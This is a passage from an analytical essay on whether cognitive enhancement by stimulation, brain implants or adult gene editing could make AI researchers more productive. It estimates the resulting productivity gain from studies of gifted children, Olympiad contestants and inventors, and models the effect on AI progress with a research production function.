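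Stimulation can also improve one of the abilities a researcher needs while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) describes an experiment in which Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh applied tDCS while people learned numerical material. Stimulating one brain area helped people learn the material but made their use of it less automatic, and stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

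Companies sell tDCS devices to the public, and hobbyists build their own. As with stimulants, a large benefit would probably be obvious by now.

### What implants have achieved

Brain implants have produced much more impressive results, but in people who had lost an ability. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, had communicated at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. Electrodes recorded her brain activity and software turned it into text. About one word in four was wrong when she could use a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In the same year, a group in San Francisco reported 78 words a minute from a woman who could not speak after a stroke. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy with a man who had ALS, at about 32 words a minute in conversation. People without a disability speak at around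 160 words a minute.

Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, first put a device in a person's brain in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used it to control a computer cursor at about 8 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. Able-bodied people manage about 10 with a mouse. Many of the implant's fine threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and Neuralink had to adjust the software to compensate for the lost signals. Twelve people had received the implant by September 2025.

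All of these devices read instructions that the brain was already sending to the mouth or hands. The patients had decided what to say or where to point, and the implant replaced a broken connection to their muscles. A faster connection would help them communicate, but it wouldn't give them better ideas. A healthy researcher already has a working connection, so even a perfect device of this kind would mainly save typing time.

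Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to enhancement. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They then stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's activity when memorising successfully, and the patients' scores on memory tests improved by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have been making up for a deficit, and people with healthy memories might not improve as much.

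### Bostrom's objection to implants

Bostrom doubts that implants will make healthy people much more intelligent. As *SRG 4* summarises his argument, the surgery carries substantial risks, implants would struggle to get information into the brain better than the senses do, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. In *Superintelligence* he points out that the retina sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a large area of the brain specialised for interpreting them. Sending in more data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could keep up. He also doubts that people could download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

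Later work supports the idea of a bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. Human senses take in roughly a hundred million times as much. Reading from a screen therefore does little to limit a researcher who wants to look something up.

In his *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen also sees little promise in linking brains to computers, because nobody knows how to write software whose output would help neurons think. He is more interested in implants that add connections within one brain. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between regions matters for intelligence. Wires could carry signals faster than nerve fibres. Such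 implants largely avoid Bostrom's objection, since they are meant to relieve a bottleneck inside the brain.

Enhancing intelligence with implants would require far better hardware. Benson-Tilsen says that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and that electrodes kill more neurons than they record. In the *FAQ*, he suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years. At three years each, getting from 10,000 to a million would take six years before anyone could start testing whether the extra connections make people better at research. Healthy researchers would also have to agree to brain surgery.

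### Editing genes in the adult brain

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and Kman, makes the most ambitious proposal. GeneSmith had worked on embryo selection, but recent progress in AI persuaded him that embryo selection might come too late. He and Kman instead proposed changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants in the brain cells of living adults, with most variants worth about a fifth of an IQ point each.

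A doctor would inject tiny bubbles of fat, similar to those in the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, into the patient's blood. The bubbles would carry instructions for making a gene editor, along with guides that direct it to the right places in the genome. Inside a brain cell, the editor would make its changes and then break down. The patient would return for further rounds, each making perhaps a hundred edits.

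The first obstacle is delivery, because the gene editor would have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. If it is carried in bubbles of fat, most of them end up in the liver, and the rest have to get past the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out. Viruses are better at entering cells, but the immune system learns to attack them, which makes repeated doses difficult. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used a simpler version of the treatment on a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease, giving him three doses of an editor made specially for him, carried in bubbles of fat. That editor had to correct only one mutation, in the liver, where the bubbles collect anyway.

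The number of edits is another obstacle. GeneSmith and Kman cite experiments that made 31 simultaneous edits with one type of editor but only three with a more versatile type, both in a cell line that is unusually easy to edit. In their model, a gain of 15 points would take up to about 250 attempted edits, even with much better data on which variants matter. Each edit could also change the wrong part of the genome, and different cells would end up with different combinations of edits. GeneSmith and Kman hope this won't matter much, since a typical neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45.

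The hardest obstacle to overcome is that an adult's brain has finished developing. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have had it since conception with people who never had it, and some variants have their effect in the womb or in childhood. For example, the activity of DCX, a gene involved in the growth of new neurons, falls by a factor of about 80 between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27. In favour of the proposal, about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and those involved in the connections between neurons stay active throughout adulthood.

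GeneSmith and Kman assumed that editing a variant in an adult would have half the usual effect, and that half of the intended edits would succeed in a typical cell. Together with some smaller losses, these assumptions remove 79% of the gain. Edits that would add 30 IQ points in an embryo, about the most that the data available in 2023 could support, would therefore add about 6 points in an adult. They thought that with data from 3 million people, 2,500 edits could add more than 100 points, while Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* puts an optimistic ceiling at 30 to 45.

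The 6-point estimate depends on the assumption that half the effect remains, for which there is no direct evidence. A reviewer of the essay thought that brain development accounts for nearly all of the effect and that perhaps 1% to 20% would remain, which would reduce the 6 points to between 0.1 and 2.5. GeneSmith proposed a good test, which is to edit adult cows and see whether they produce more milk, a trait that geneticists can already predict well from DNA. He gave himself a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. The first human trials would treat a brain disease such as depression or Alzheimer's, and enhancement trials would follow only if those went well.

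### Whether adult methods would be faster

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that an adult method would be better if it arrived sooner, but expects one to take decades. Polygenic scores draw on large genetic studies, but there are no comparable data on people whose brains were altered as adults, so researchers would have to learn by experiment. Each experiment might take months or years, because they would have to develop the treatment, apply it and wait for the person to learn to use any new ability. They would need intelligence tests on which practice alone doesn't raise scores. Animals would be of little use except to check safety. With a small market and little funding, researchers couldn't run many experiments at once.

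Benson-Tilsen says he could easily be wrong, and that he would probably leave his own work to join a programme for adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the average in intelligence because he thinks making AI safe will require them, so he dismisses drugs and most kinds of stimulation as far too weak. But a much smaller gain could change an AI timeline if most AI researchers got it.

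A reader's reply under the *FAQ* makes the best case for adult methods. Researchers can test an adult soon after treatment, and adults can consent, which should make trials easier to get approved. Benson-Tilsen answers that genetic methods don't need such tests, because researchers can already learn what the genes do from natural variation. He adds that laws can change. His point about natural variation is fairly convincing for gains within the normal range, but much less so for gains far beyond it.

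Even if he is right that adult methods will take decades, they could still be faster than embryo selection. On fairly optimistic assumptions, the first children chosen from 100 or more embryos would reach 25 in 2063. If each round of adult experiments took two years, a programme that started in 2027 could complete only one round by 2029, but 11 consecutive rounds by 2050 and 18 by 2063.

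## How much more research abler people produce

A researcher who gained 15 IQ points would probably produce about 25% more research, although anything from 8% more to twice as much is defensible. Nobody has raised researchers' intelligence and measured the effect on their output, so any estimate of the productivity multiplier, *k*, has to come from comparing people who already differ in ability.

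Most of the best-known studies also combine ability's effect on how much a researcher produces with its effect on who becomes a researcher. Cleverer children are more likely to become researchers, which increases the number of researchers but isn't part of *k*, since *k* compares the same researcher with and without enhancement.

### Children with exceptional test scores

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). He gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university admissions exam meant for students four or five years older, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate very able children from exceptionally able ones.

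*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that 30% of its first participants who had scored at least 500 on the maths or verbal section of the SAT, roughly the top 1 in 200 for their age, had a doctorate by their early thirties, counting law and medical degrees. Among those who had scored at least 700, the top 1 in 10,000, the share was 50%. If IQ follows a bell curve, the two groups would average IQs of about 143 and 159, so a difference of 16 points went with a two-thirds higher chance of a doctorate.

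The differences are larger for the degrees that lead to AI research. Among men in the top 1 in 100, 5.6% earned a doctorate in maths, engineering, computer science or the physical sciences. The figure was 13.1% in the top 1 in 200 and 28% among those who had scored at least 700 in maths. The groups joined the study up to ten years apart, so some of this fivefold increase may reflect changes over that period. The increase also doesn't measure how much research each scientist produces.

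Patents are closer to a measure of output. About 1% of American adults hold one, compared with 14.5% of SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 by their mid-thirties. In a replication at Duke University, described by the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, 9% of 259 equally high scorers had a patent by age 40. If the chance of holding a patent rises by the same proportion with each point of IQ, these figures imply that it is 1.7 to 2 times as high for every 15 additional IQ points.

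That is probably too high for *k*, because it includes the effect of choosing a technical career. Lubinski and Benbow also followed graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments. Most of these students presumably had lower scores than the top 1 in 10,000, yet 26.6% held patents, nearly twice the share in SMPY's ablest group. Working in a field where people patent things made more difference to whether someone held a patent than an exceptional score at 12.

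*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) removed part of this effect by comparing 1,586 SMPY participants only with others whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. This is better evidence that ability raises a researcher's output, but the measure doesn't distinguish a person with one paper from a person with a hundred.

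SMPY's results also count against the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research on such a threshold and found little consistent evidence for one. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and the reported thresholds differed. This matters for *k* because most AI researchers probably have IQs above 120 already, so if there were a threshold there, making them cleverer would not increase their research output.

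### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems each year for teams of school students from around the world. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They compared contestants from the same country and year, and measured output by publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

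Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation was 11 points, so people who scored one standard deviation higher later had, on average, about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later achievement.

Here too, many of the extra publications come from people who stayed in mathematics. Only 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and scoring 11 points higher raised the chance by 11 percentage points. Contestants who became programmers or bankers count as having produced almost nothing, however good they were at their jobs.

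Agarwal and Gaule therefore also compared medallists who had maths doctorates with other maths doctorate holders. The medallists published more and were cited more, even when compared with graduates of the ten leading departments, and the gap was much wider for the highest honours. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of those departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

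The fiftyfold figure is a poor guide to *k*. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, and that limit would stay the same if every mathematician became twice as good. The ratio also rests on only about nine medalists among the 4,710 contestants. Still, the pattern suggests that ability matters more for exceptional work than for routine work. If AI progress depends mostly on a few major ideas, *k* should be higher than a count of papers suggests.

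### Conscripts, schoolchildren and inventors

Two large studies cover a wider range of ability. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched Finnish patent records to the test results of young men entering military service. Men with higher scores in visuospatial reasoning, the ability to manipulate shapes in the mind, were more likely to become inventors. Agarwal and Gaule describe the association as significant but relatively weak.

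Aghion's team also compared brothers close in age, who share their parents and most of their upbringing. The brother with the higher score was still more likely to become an inventor, so the association doesn't come only from clever children having richer or better-educated parents. This study accounts for family background better than the others here, but it measures who becomes an inventor, so its results can't be converted directly into *k*.

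The American study, by Alex Bell and colleagues (2019), matched patent records to family income and, for children in New York City, to maths scores from as early as third grade (age eight or nine). Higher scorers were more likely to become inventors, but mainly if they came from well-off families. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. Third-grade scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children.

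### Motivation, schooling and opportunity

A child who does well in maths at 12 may also enjoy maths, work hard at it and have parents who encourage it. Enhancement might raise ability without changing any of these. All the associations above therefore probably overstate the effect of ability alone.

SMPY is especially open to this objection because Stanley wanted to study the children and also to nurture their intellect and improve their chances of changing the world (Nature, 2016). A reader's comment under Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* cites the writer Erik Hoel's criticism that 95% of the participants in one SMPY study had accelerated schooling of some kind. Such schooling may well have helped. Wai, Lubinski and colleagues (2010) found that the participants with notable careers in science had received more advanced teaching in science and maths before university than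 the rest.

Acceleration can't explain the whole pattern, though. If nearly everyone in a sample had it, it doesn't explain the difference between higher and lower scorers, unless the higher scorers had much more of it.

How much to reduce *k* to account for schooling depends on the enhancement technology. Teachers will treat a child born from an embryo selected for high intelligence as clever, and the child will get harder books, faster classes and better universities. This extra schooling results from the enhancement, so it belongs in *k*. A 40-year-old who starts taking an intelligence-enhancing drug gets none of it, so the same gain in IQ should produce a higher *k* for enhanced children than for enhanced adults.

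Opportunity has a large effect even among the most able. Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score. That gap is about as large as the increase in output that 13 more Olympiad points would have brought, and 13 points is more than one standard deviation. They suggest that contestants in poor countries may have worse universities, less research funding or better-paid options outside research. An enhanced child in the same position would face the same obstacles.

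*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reviews evidence that people whose maths scores exceed their verbal scores are more likely to earn science degrees and patents. This difference, known as maths tilt, is unrelated to general intelligence, and raising every ability equally would not change it. Studies that select people by maths scores, as SMPY and the Olympiad do, therefore partly measure a specific talent that a general enhancement wouldn't provide.

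### Why studies of researchers can show too little

Comparing scientists with one another has the opposite problem, because universities and companies have already rejected most people with low scores. Those who remain cover a narrow range of ability, which weakens the correlation between ability and research output. Similarly, height predicts success in basketball less well among professionals, who are all very tall, than it would among the public.

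Selection also creates a misleading trade-off between cleverness and other traits. Suppose a laboratory hires people who are either exceptionally clever or exceptionally determined. Its less clever staff will tend to be more determined, because otherwise they would not have been hired. Cleverness may then seem to make no difference to their output, even though each of them would do better if they were cleverer.

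Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, reported that winners of programming contests tended to do worse in their jobs there. Selection alone could have produced that result, if Google had hired contest winners despite weaknesses that would have ruled out other applicants. Norvig later withdrew the claim because the correlation disappeared when Google collected more data.

SMPY avoids most of this problem because Stanley chose children by their test scores, long before they had careers. Agarwal and Gaule likewise included every contestant, whether or not they became mathematicians. SMPY's participants also vary a great deal in ability. Lubinski and Benbow point out that IQs in the top 1% start at about 137 and can exceed 200 on tests that report scores that high, so more than a third of the whole IQ range lies within that 1%.

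### A few people write most of the papers

Scientific output is very unequal. Marek Kwiek's 2016 study of more than 17,000 academics in 11 European countries found that the most productive tenth wrote almost half of all publications. If that share is 45%, a member of that tenth publishes about seven times as much as the average member of the other nine tenths. IQ scores follow a bell curve without such a long tail, so either modest differences in ability lead to very large differences in output, or something other than ability must contribute.

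One explanation, proposed by William Shockley in 1957, is that research needs several abilities at once. Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for racist claims about intelligence, listed eight requirements for publishing a paper, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop and writing up the results. If output depends on the product of the eight, someone who is 50% better at each publishes about 25 times as much. On this view, an enhancement that improves all eight by 5% raises output by 48%, but one that improves only two by 5% raises it by 10%.

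The other explanation is accumulated advantage. A young scientist who has an early success gets a grant, which pays for students and equipment, which lead to more papers and another grant. Kwiek (2018), in *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, notes that this process can turn small differences in talent into disproportionate differences in success. Even luck can start it. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) studied young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a large grant and whose reviewer scores were almost identical. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding.

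Because of accumulated advantage, an individual researcher's *k* can overstate how much a whole field would gain from greater ability. Suppose one researcher becomes slightly cleverer, wins the grants and students that a rival would have had, and doubles her output. Her own *k* is 2, but much of her gain is the rival's loss. If everybody in the field becomes slightly cleverer, nobody gains an advantage over anyone else, and the field gets only the direct benefit of greater ability. A forecast for the whole field should therefore leave out the gain that comes from winning scarce resources.

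Both explanations are probably partly right, but the correlation between test scores and achievement suggests that general intelligence accounts for only a small part of the inequality. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis by Maciej Karwowski and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.19 for creative achievement in science. Persistence, luck, health, a good supervisor and many other factors could also contribute. The true correlation could be higher, because most of the studies asked people to report their own achievements and the meta-analysis excluded gifted samples such as SMPY.

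SMPY's participants show that research output depends on much besides ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) followed 1,650 of them into middle age, nearly all of whom had been in the top 1% of mathematical ability as children. They had published 7,572 refereed articles, between four and five each on average. But only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and most of the others had presumably written very few articles or none.

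### When a leading scientist dies

A brilliant researcher adds less to a field than a list of their papers suggests if someone else would have made the same discoveries a little later.

The early deaths of eminent scientists give some indication of how much they add to research. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly or while still active, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, so the loss went beyond the papers the dead scientists would have written themselves.

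A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at the fields of 452 such scientists. After a scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these people were new to the field and may have stayed away while the scientist and their allies dominated it. An eminent scientist's own output can therefore overstate what they add to the field.

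These scientists were already well known, and had often made their main discoveries, before they died. The studies therefore provide more evidence about the value of a leader's later years than about what would have happened if the leader had never worked in the field.

The arrival of talented outsiders is a closer match for enhancement, and two studies of it reached different results. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1992. American mathematicians who worked on similar topics published less, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. By contrast, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found that patents by American inventors rose by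 31% in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Nazi Germany.

The difference may arise because American universities had a fairly fixed number of posts for mathematicians in the 1990s, so a Soviet arrival often took one that an American would have held. AI companies have been expanding quickly, and enhancing their existing staff doesn't take anyone's post. The chemists are therefore probably the better comparison for AI. However, several companies often work on the same idea at once, and a cleverer researcher who reaches it a month before a competitor brings it forward by only a month.

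### Evidence from AI and programming

AI companies pay the best researchers many times more than the rest, but that doesn't mean the best are many times more productive. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. If a company spends $10 billion on computing power, someone who makes it 1% more useful is worth $100 million to the company, even if the next candidate could have made it 0.9% more useful. Meta may also have wanted Deitke's knowledge of how other laboratories work, or wanted to keep him from joining a competitor.

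Some forecasts need a figure for the gap between the best researchers and typical ones. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, has an input for how much better the best researchers at an AI company are at choosing experiments than the median researcher there. The obvious way to estimate this input is to ask researchers, but their answer would not be *k*, because the best researchers differ from the median in more than IQ.

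The gap between the best and the median researcher can be much larger than the gain from 15 IQ points. Suppose researchers agree that the best person in a thousand gets four times as much out of the same experiments as the median person. That person is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation of research ability multiplies output by about 1.57. Suppose also that IQ has a correlation of 0.3 with research ability among AI researchers, and that their IQs have a standard deviation of 10 points. A gain of 15 points is then 1.5 standard deviations of IQ, but should raise research ability by only 0.45 standard deviations, which gives a *k* of 1.22, or a gain of 22%.

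Programming is the activity closest to research that has much experimental data. A study from the 1960s became famous for the claim that the best programmers were 28 times as fast as the worst. Lutz Prechelt (1999) corrected that figure and collected data from many later experiments in which several people had done the same task. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. That implies that programming speed increases by a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, close to the value in the example above. This factor doesn't account for the choice of what to program, where an exceptional researcher may have the greatest advantage.

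### A range for *k*

By a rough calculation, raising intelligence by one standard deviation (15 points) would multiply a researcher's output by about 1.25. If the top tenth of academics write 45% of publications and output follows a lognormal distribution, an academic whose log output is one standard deviation above the median publishes about 3.2 times as much as the median academic. With a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and scientific achievement, one more standard deviation of intelligence would raise log output by 0.19 standard deviations. The calculation combines a correlation from the general population with a spread from academics, and it treats the correlation as entirely causal. Motivation and schooling account for some of the correlation, which makes 1.25 too high, while narrow samples and unreliable measures of achievement make it too low. There is no good way to tell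 which error is larger.

A lower estimate assumes that only a third of the effect on log output is real, and that differences in background or competition for the same resources explain the rest. A higher estimate assumes that productivity explains the whole difference in patents between SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 and the general population. The table gives *k* for three IQ gains, assuming each extra point multiplies output by the same factor.

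| Gain in IQ points | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 30 (beyond the data) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

The estimates in the high column could still be too low for work that depends on rare breakthroughs. Olympiad scores predicted citations more strongly than they predicted publications, and they predicted the highest honours most strongly. But nobody has shown that progress in AI depends more on breakthroughs than on the many small improvements that large teams make. Competition for prizes also exaggerates the link between scores and success most where that link looks strongest.

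The first two rows stay within the range researchers have studied. If a typical AI researcher has an IQ of 130, which is a guess, a gain of 15 points takes them to 145, and SMPY has followed hundreds of people at about that level. A gain of 30 takes them to 160, around the average of SMPY's most able group and about as high as tests can reliably measure. The same gain takes someone who starts at 145 to 175, where there are no useful data. Each further point might help less there, or more if such people could solve problems nobody else can. The last row just extends the same curve.

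For drugs, the low column is the more natural starting point, since stimulants didn't improve people's results in the knapsack trial. The values for embryo selection should be somewhat higher, because a cleverer child also gets a different education, but realistic gains from it are mostly well below 15 points. Even with the high column's assumptions, the hundredfold increase suggested in The Uncertain Future would require a gain of more than 100 IQ points.

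A modest *k* can still matter if enough researchers are enhanced. If a third of AI researchers gained 15 points, the best guess implies that total research output would rise by about 8%. If AI progress also sped up by 8% from 2036, that would be just enough to bring the Forecasting Research Institute's date forward from 2050 to 2049.

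## From more research effort to faster AI progress

If enhancement made AI researchers 10% more productive overall, AI progress would probably speed up by only 1% or 2%. The gain would be small because research also needs computing power, and a large part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs rather than better methods. The effect could be several times larger if progress depends on rare ideas that only exceptional people find.

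### The research production function

A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of progress from researchers, computing power and the knowledge already gained. Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. With computing power added, a simple version for AI is

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *L*ᵃ × *C*ᵇ / *A*ᵈ.

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. *L* is effective labour, the number of researchers with each enhanced researcher counted *k* times. *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *θ* is a constant.

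The exponent *a* determines how much extra labour helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, and if *a* is 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by 41%. The exponent *b* does the same for computing power. The exponent *d* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows. If *d* is 1, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the next 1% improvement takes twice as much work.

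Enhancing a share *s* of researchers changes only *L* at first, and the pace of algorithmic progress rises by a factor of

(1 + *s*(*k* − 1))ᵃ.

For example, if 5% of researchers are enhanced and each produces three times as much, effective labour rises by 10%. With an exponent of 0.5, algorithms improve about 5% faster. The table shows results for different values of all three numbers. A *k* of 1.25 is the best guess for a gain of 15 IQ points, while a *k* of 3 would require an IQ gain far outside the range of the existing data.

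| Share enhanced | *k* | Extra effective labour | Extra pace, *a* = 0.2 | Extra pace, *a* = 0.33 | Extra pace, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3 | 10% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| One third | 1.25 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Everyone | 1.25 | 25% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Half | 3 | 100% | 15% | 26% | 41% |

### What company budgets imply about the exponent

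The best evidence for *a* comes from how AI companies spend their money. If a company could make more progress by spending its last dollar on researchers instead of chips, it should hire more researchers. Once it has the balance right, each input's share of its research budget matches that input's share of the exponents. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that 59% to 75% of research spending goes to computing power, which leaves about a third for people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and others that salaries were also about a third of the cost of training AI models.

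This gives an *a* of about a third if doubling both people and chips would double the pace of progress. The pace would probably less than double, because larger fields duplicate more work and some steps have to happen in order. If doubling both made progress only 1.5 times as fast, *a* would be about 0.2. But that reduction may be smaller for enhancement than for hiring, since making existing researchers more capable doesn't add to the number of teams working on the same idea. A third is therefore a reasonable central value, and 0.5 is on the high side.

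Budgets reflect companies' beliefs, which can be wrong. They also reflect the value of hiring slightly more of the kind of workers companies already have, which may be a poor guide to the value of people with abilities that nobody in today's workforce has.

With an exponent this low, intelligence enhancement would have much less effect than the estimates of *k* suggested. If a third of AI researchers gained 15 IQ points, algorithms would improve only 2.7% faster. To bring the arrival of human-level AI forward from 2050 to 2049, they would have to improve 8% faster from 2036. That would take a 25% rise in effective labour, so every AI researcher in the world would need to gain 15 points.

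### Better algorithms are only part of AI progress

AI systems improve because algorithms get better and because developers train them with more computing power. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold. If a system's ability depends on the product of the two, algorithms account for a little over 40% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. A more recent estimate, which counts every kind of software improvement, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the share to about 60%.

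The speed-up factor *m* for AI as a whole is therefore smaller than the speed-up in algorithms. If *w* is the share of progress that comes from algorithms,

*m* = 1 + *w* × ((1 + *s*(*k* − 1))ᵃ − 1).

With 10% more effective labour, *m* is between 1.02 and 1.03 if the exponent is 0.5, and between 1.01 and 1.02 if the exponent is a third.

Algorithms could account for a much larger share of AI progress by the time enhanced people start work, because training budgets can't keep growing this fast for decades. Enhancement might also speed up hardware progress if chip designers take the same drug as AI researchers, but factories and power stations would still take years to build.

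### Harder ideas and a lead that stops growing

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded in a 2020 paper that ideas are getting harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort, so progress per researcher has fallen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern in drug development.

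For AI, researchers usually estimate the return to research, *r*, which equals (*a* + *b*)/*d*. Permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2ʳ. Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their figures imply an *r* slightly below 1.

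If doubling people and chips would double the pace, these values mean each doubling of efficiency makes further improvement roughly 1.4 to 2 times as hard. The estimates are very uncertain. For instance, language models rely on an idea from computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the work behind them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues whose median estimates were above 1 in several areas of software, though not by a statistically significant amount.

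Whether *r* is above or below 1 is crucial to the debate about automated research, because AI that improves itself can keep accelerating only if returns are high enough. It matters less for human enhancement, because as long as ideas get harder to find at all, a one-off rise in researchers' ability gives the field a lead that eventually stops growing, whatever the value of *r*.

Suppose enhancement keeps total research effort, meaning people and chips combined, 5% above its baseline. At first, progress is up to 5% faster. But as the field gets ahead, it reaches each problem earlier, when it has fewer staff and chips to work on it, so its speed advantage shrinks. If effort triples every year, baseline effort reaches the enhanced level 16 days later, so enhancement can never save more than 16 days.

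Research effort can't triple every year until the 2050s, since 25 triplings would multiply it more than 800 billion times. If growth in effort had slowed to 10% a year by 2036, 5% more effort from then on would bring a 2050 date forward by four and a half months. The shifting rule gives eight months if *m* stays at 1.05. A constant *m* therefore overstates the effect of a single round of enhancement, especially while companies are still expanding quickly. It is more accurate if the share of enhanced researchers, or the size of their gains, keeps rising.

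### When experiments have to wait for chips

AI is an experimental field, and most of its experiments have to share a limited supply of chips. Epoch's Josh You estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other work. If every chip is already in use, researchers who write code faster still have to wait to run their experiments.

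Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit on how much a project speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people's work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If the people work 25% faster, the project takes 90% as long as before. Even if they worked infinitely fast, it would still take half as long as before.

Researchers can get around that limit by choosing better experiments. If each experiment taught them 25% more, the project would go 25% faster on the same chips. They could also test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early or find mistakes before using any chips. AI 2027 relies on this argument in predicting large speed-ups from AI. It points out that an AI with excellent judgement about experiments could more than double the pace of research without speeding up the experiments themselves.

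*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on that forecast, objects that AI research involves many more activities than choosing and running experiments, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some of these would delay the rest. This objection applies to enhanced people as much as to AI. The essay also argues that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to carry them out. That doesn't apply to enhanced people, who would start with a human researcher's judgement and, if enhancement works as hoped, improve it.

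How much the supply of chips limits the gain therefore depends on what the enhancement improves. A stimulant that helps people work longer hours would mostly increase demand for chips. One that improved their judgement would help them make better use of the chips they have, but the stimulant trials give no reason to expect existing drugs to do this.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

The production function above assumes that a given percentage increase in labour always has the same effect, however few chips there are. A more general version drops this assumption. It combines labour and computing power into research effort *R*:

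*R* = (*q* × *C*ᵖ + (1 − *q*) × *L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

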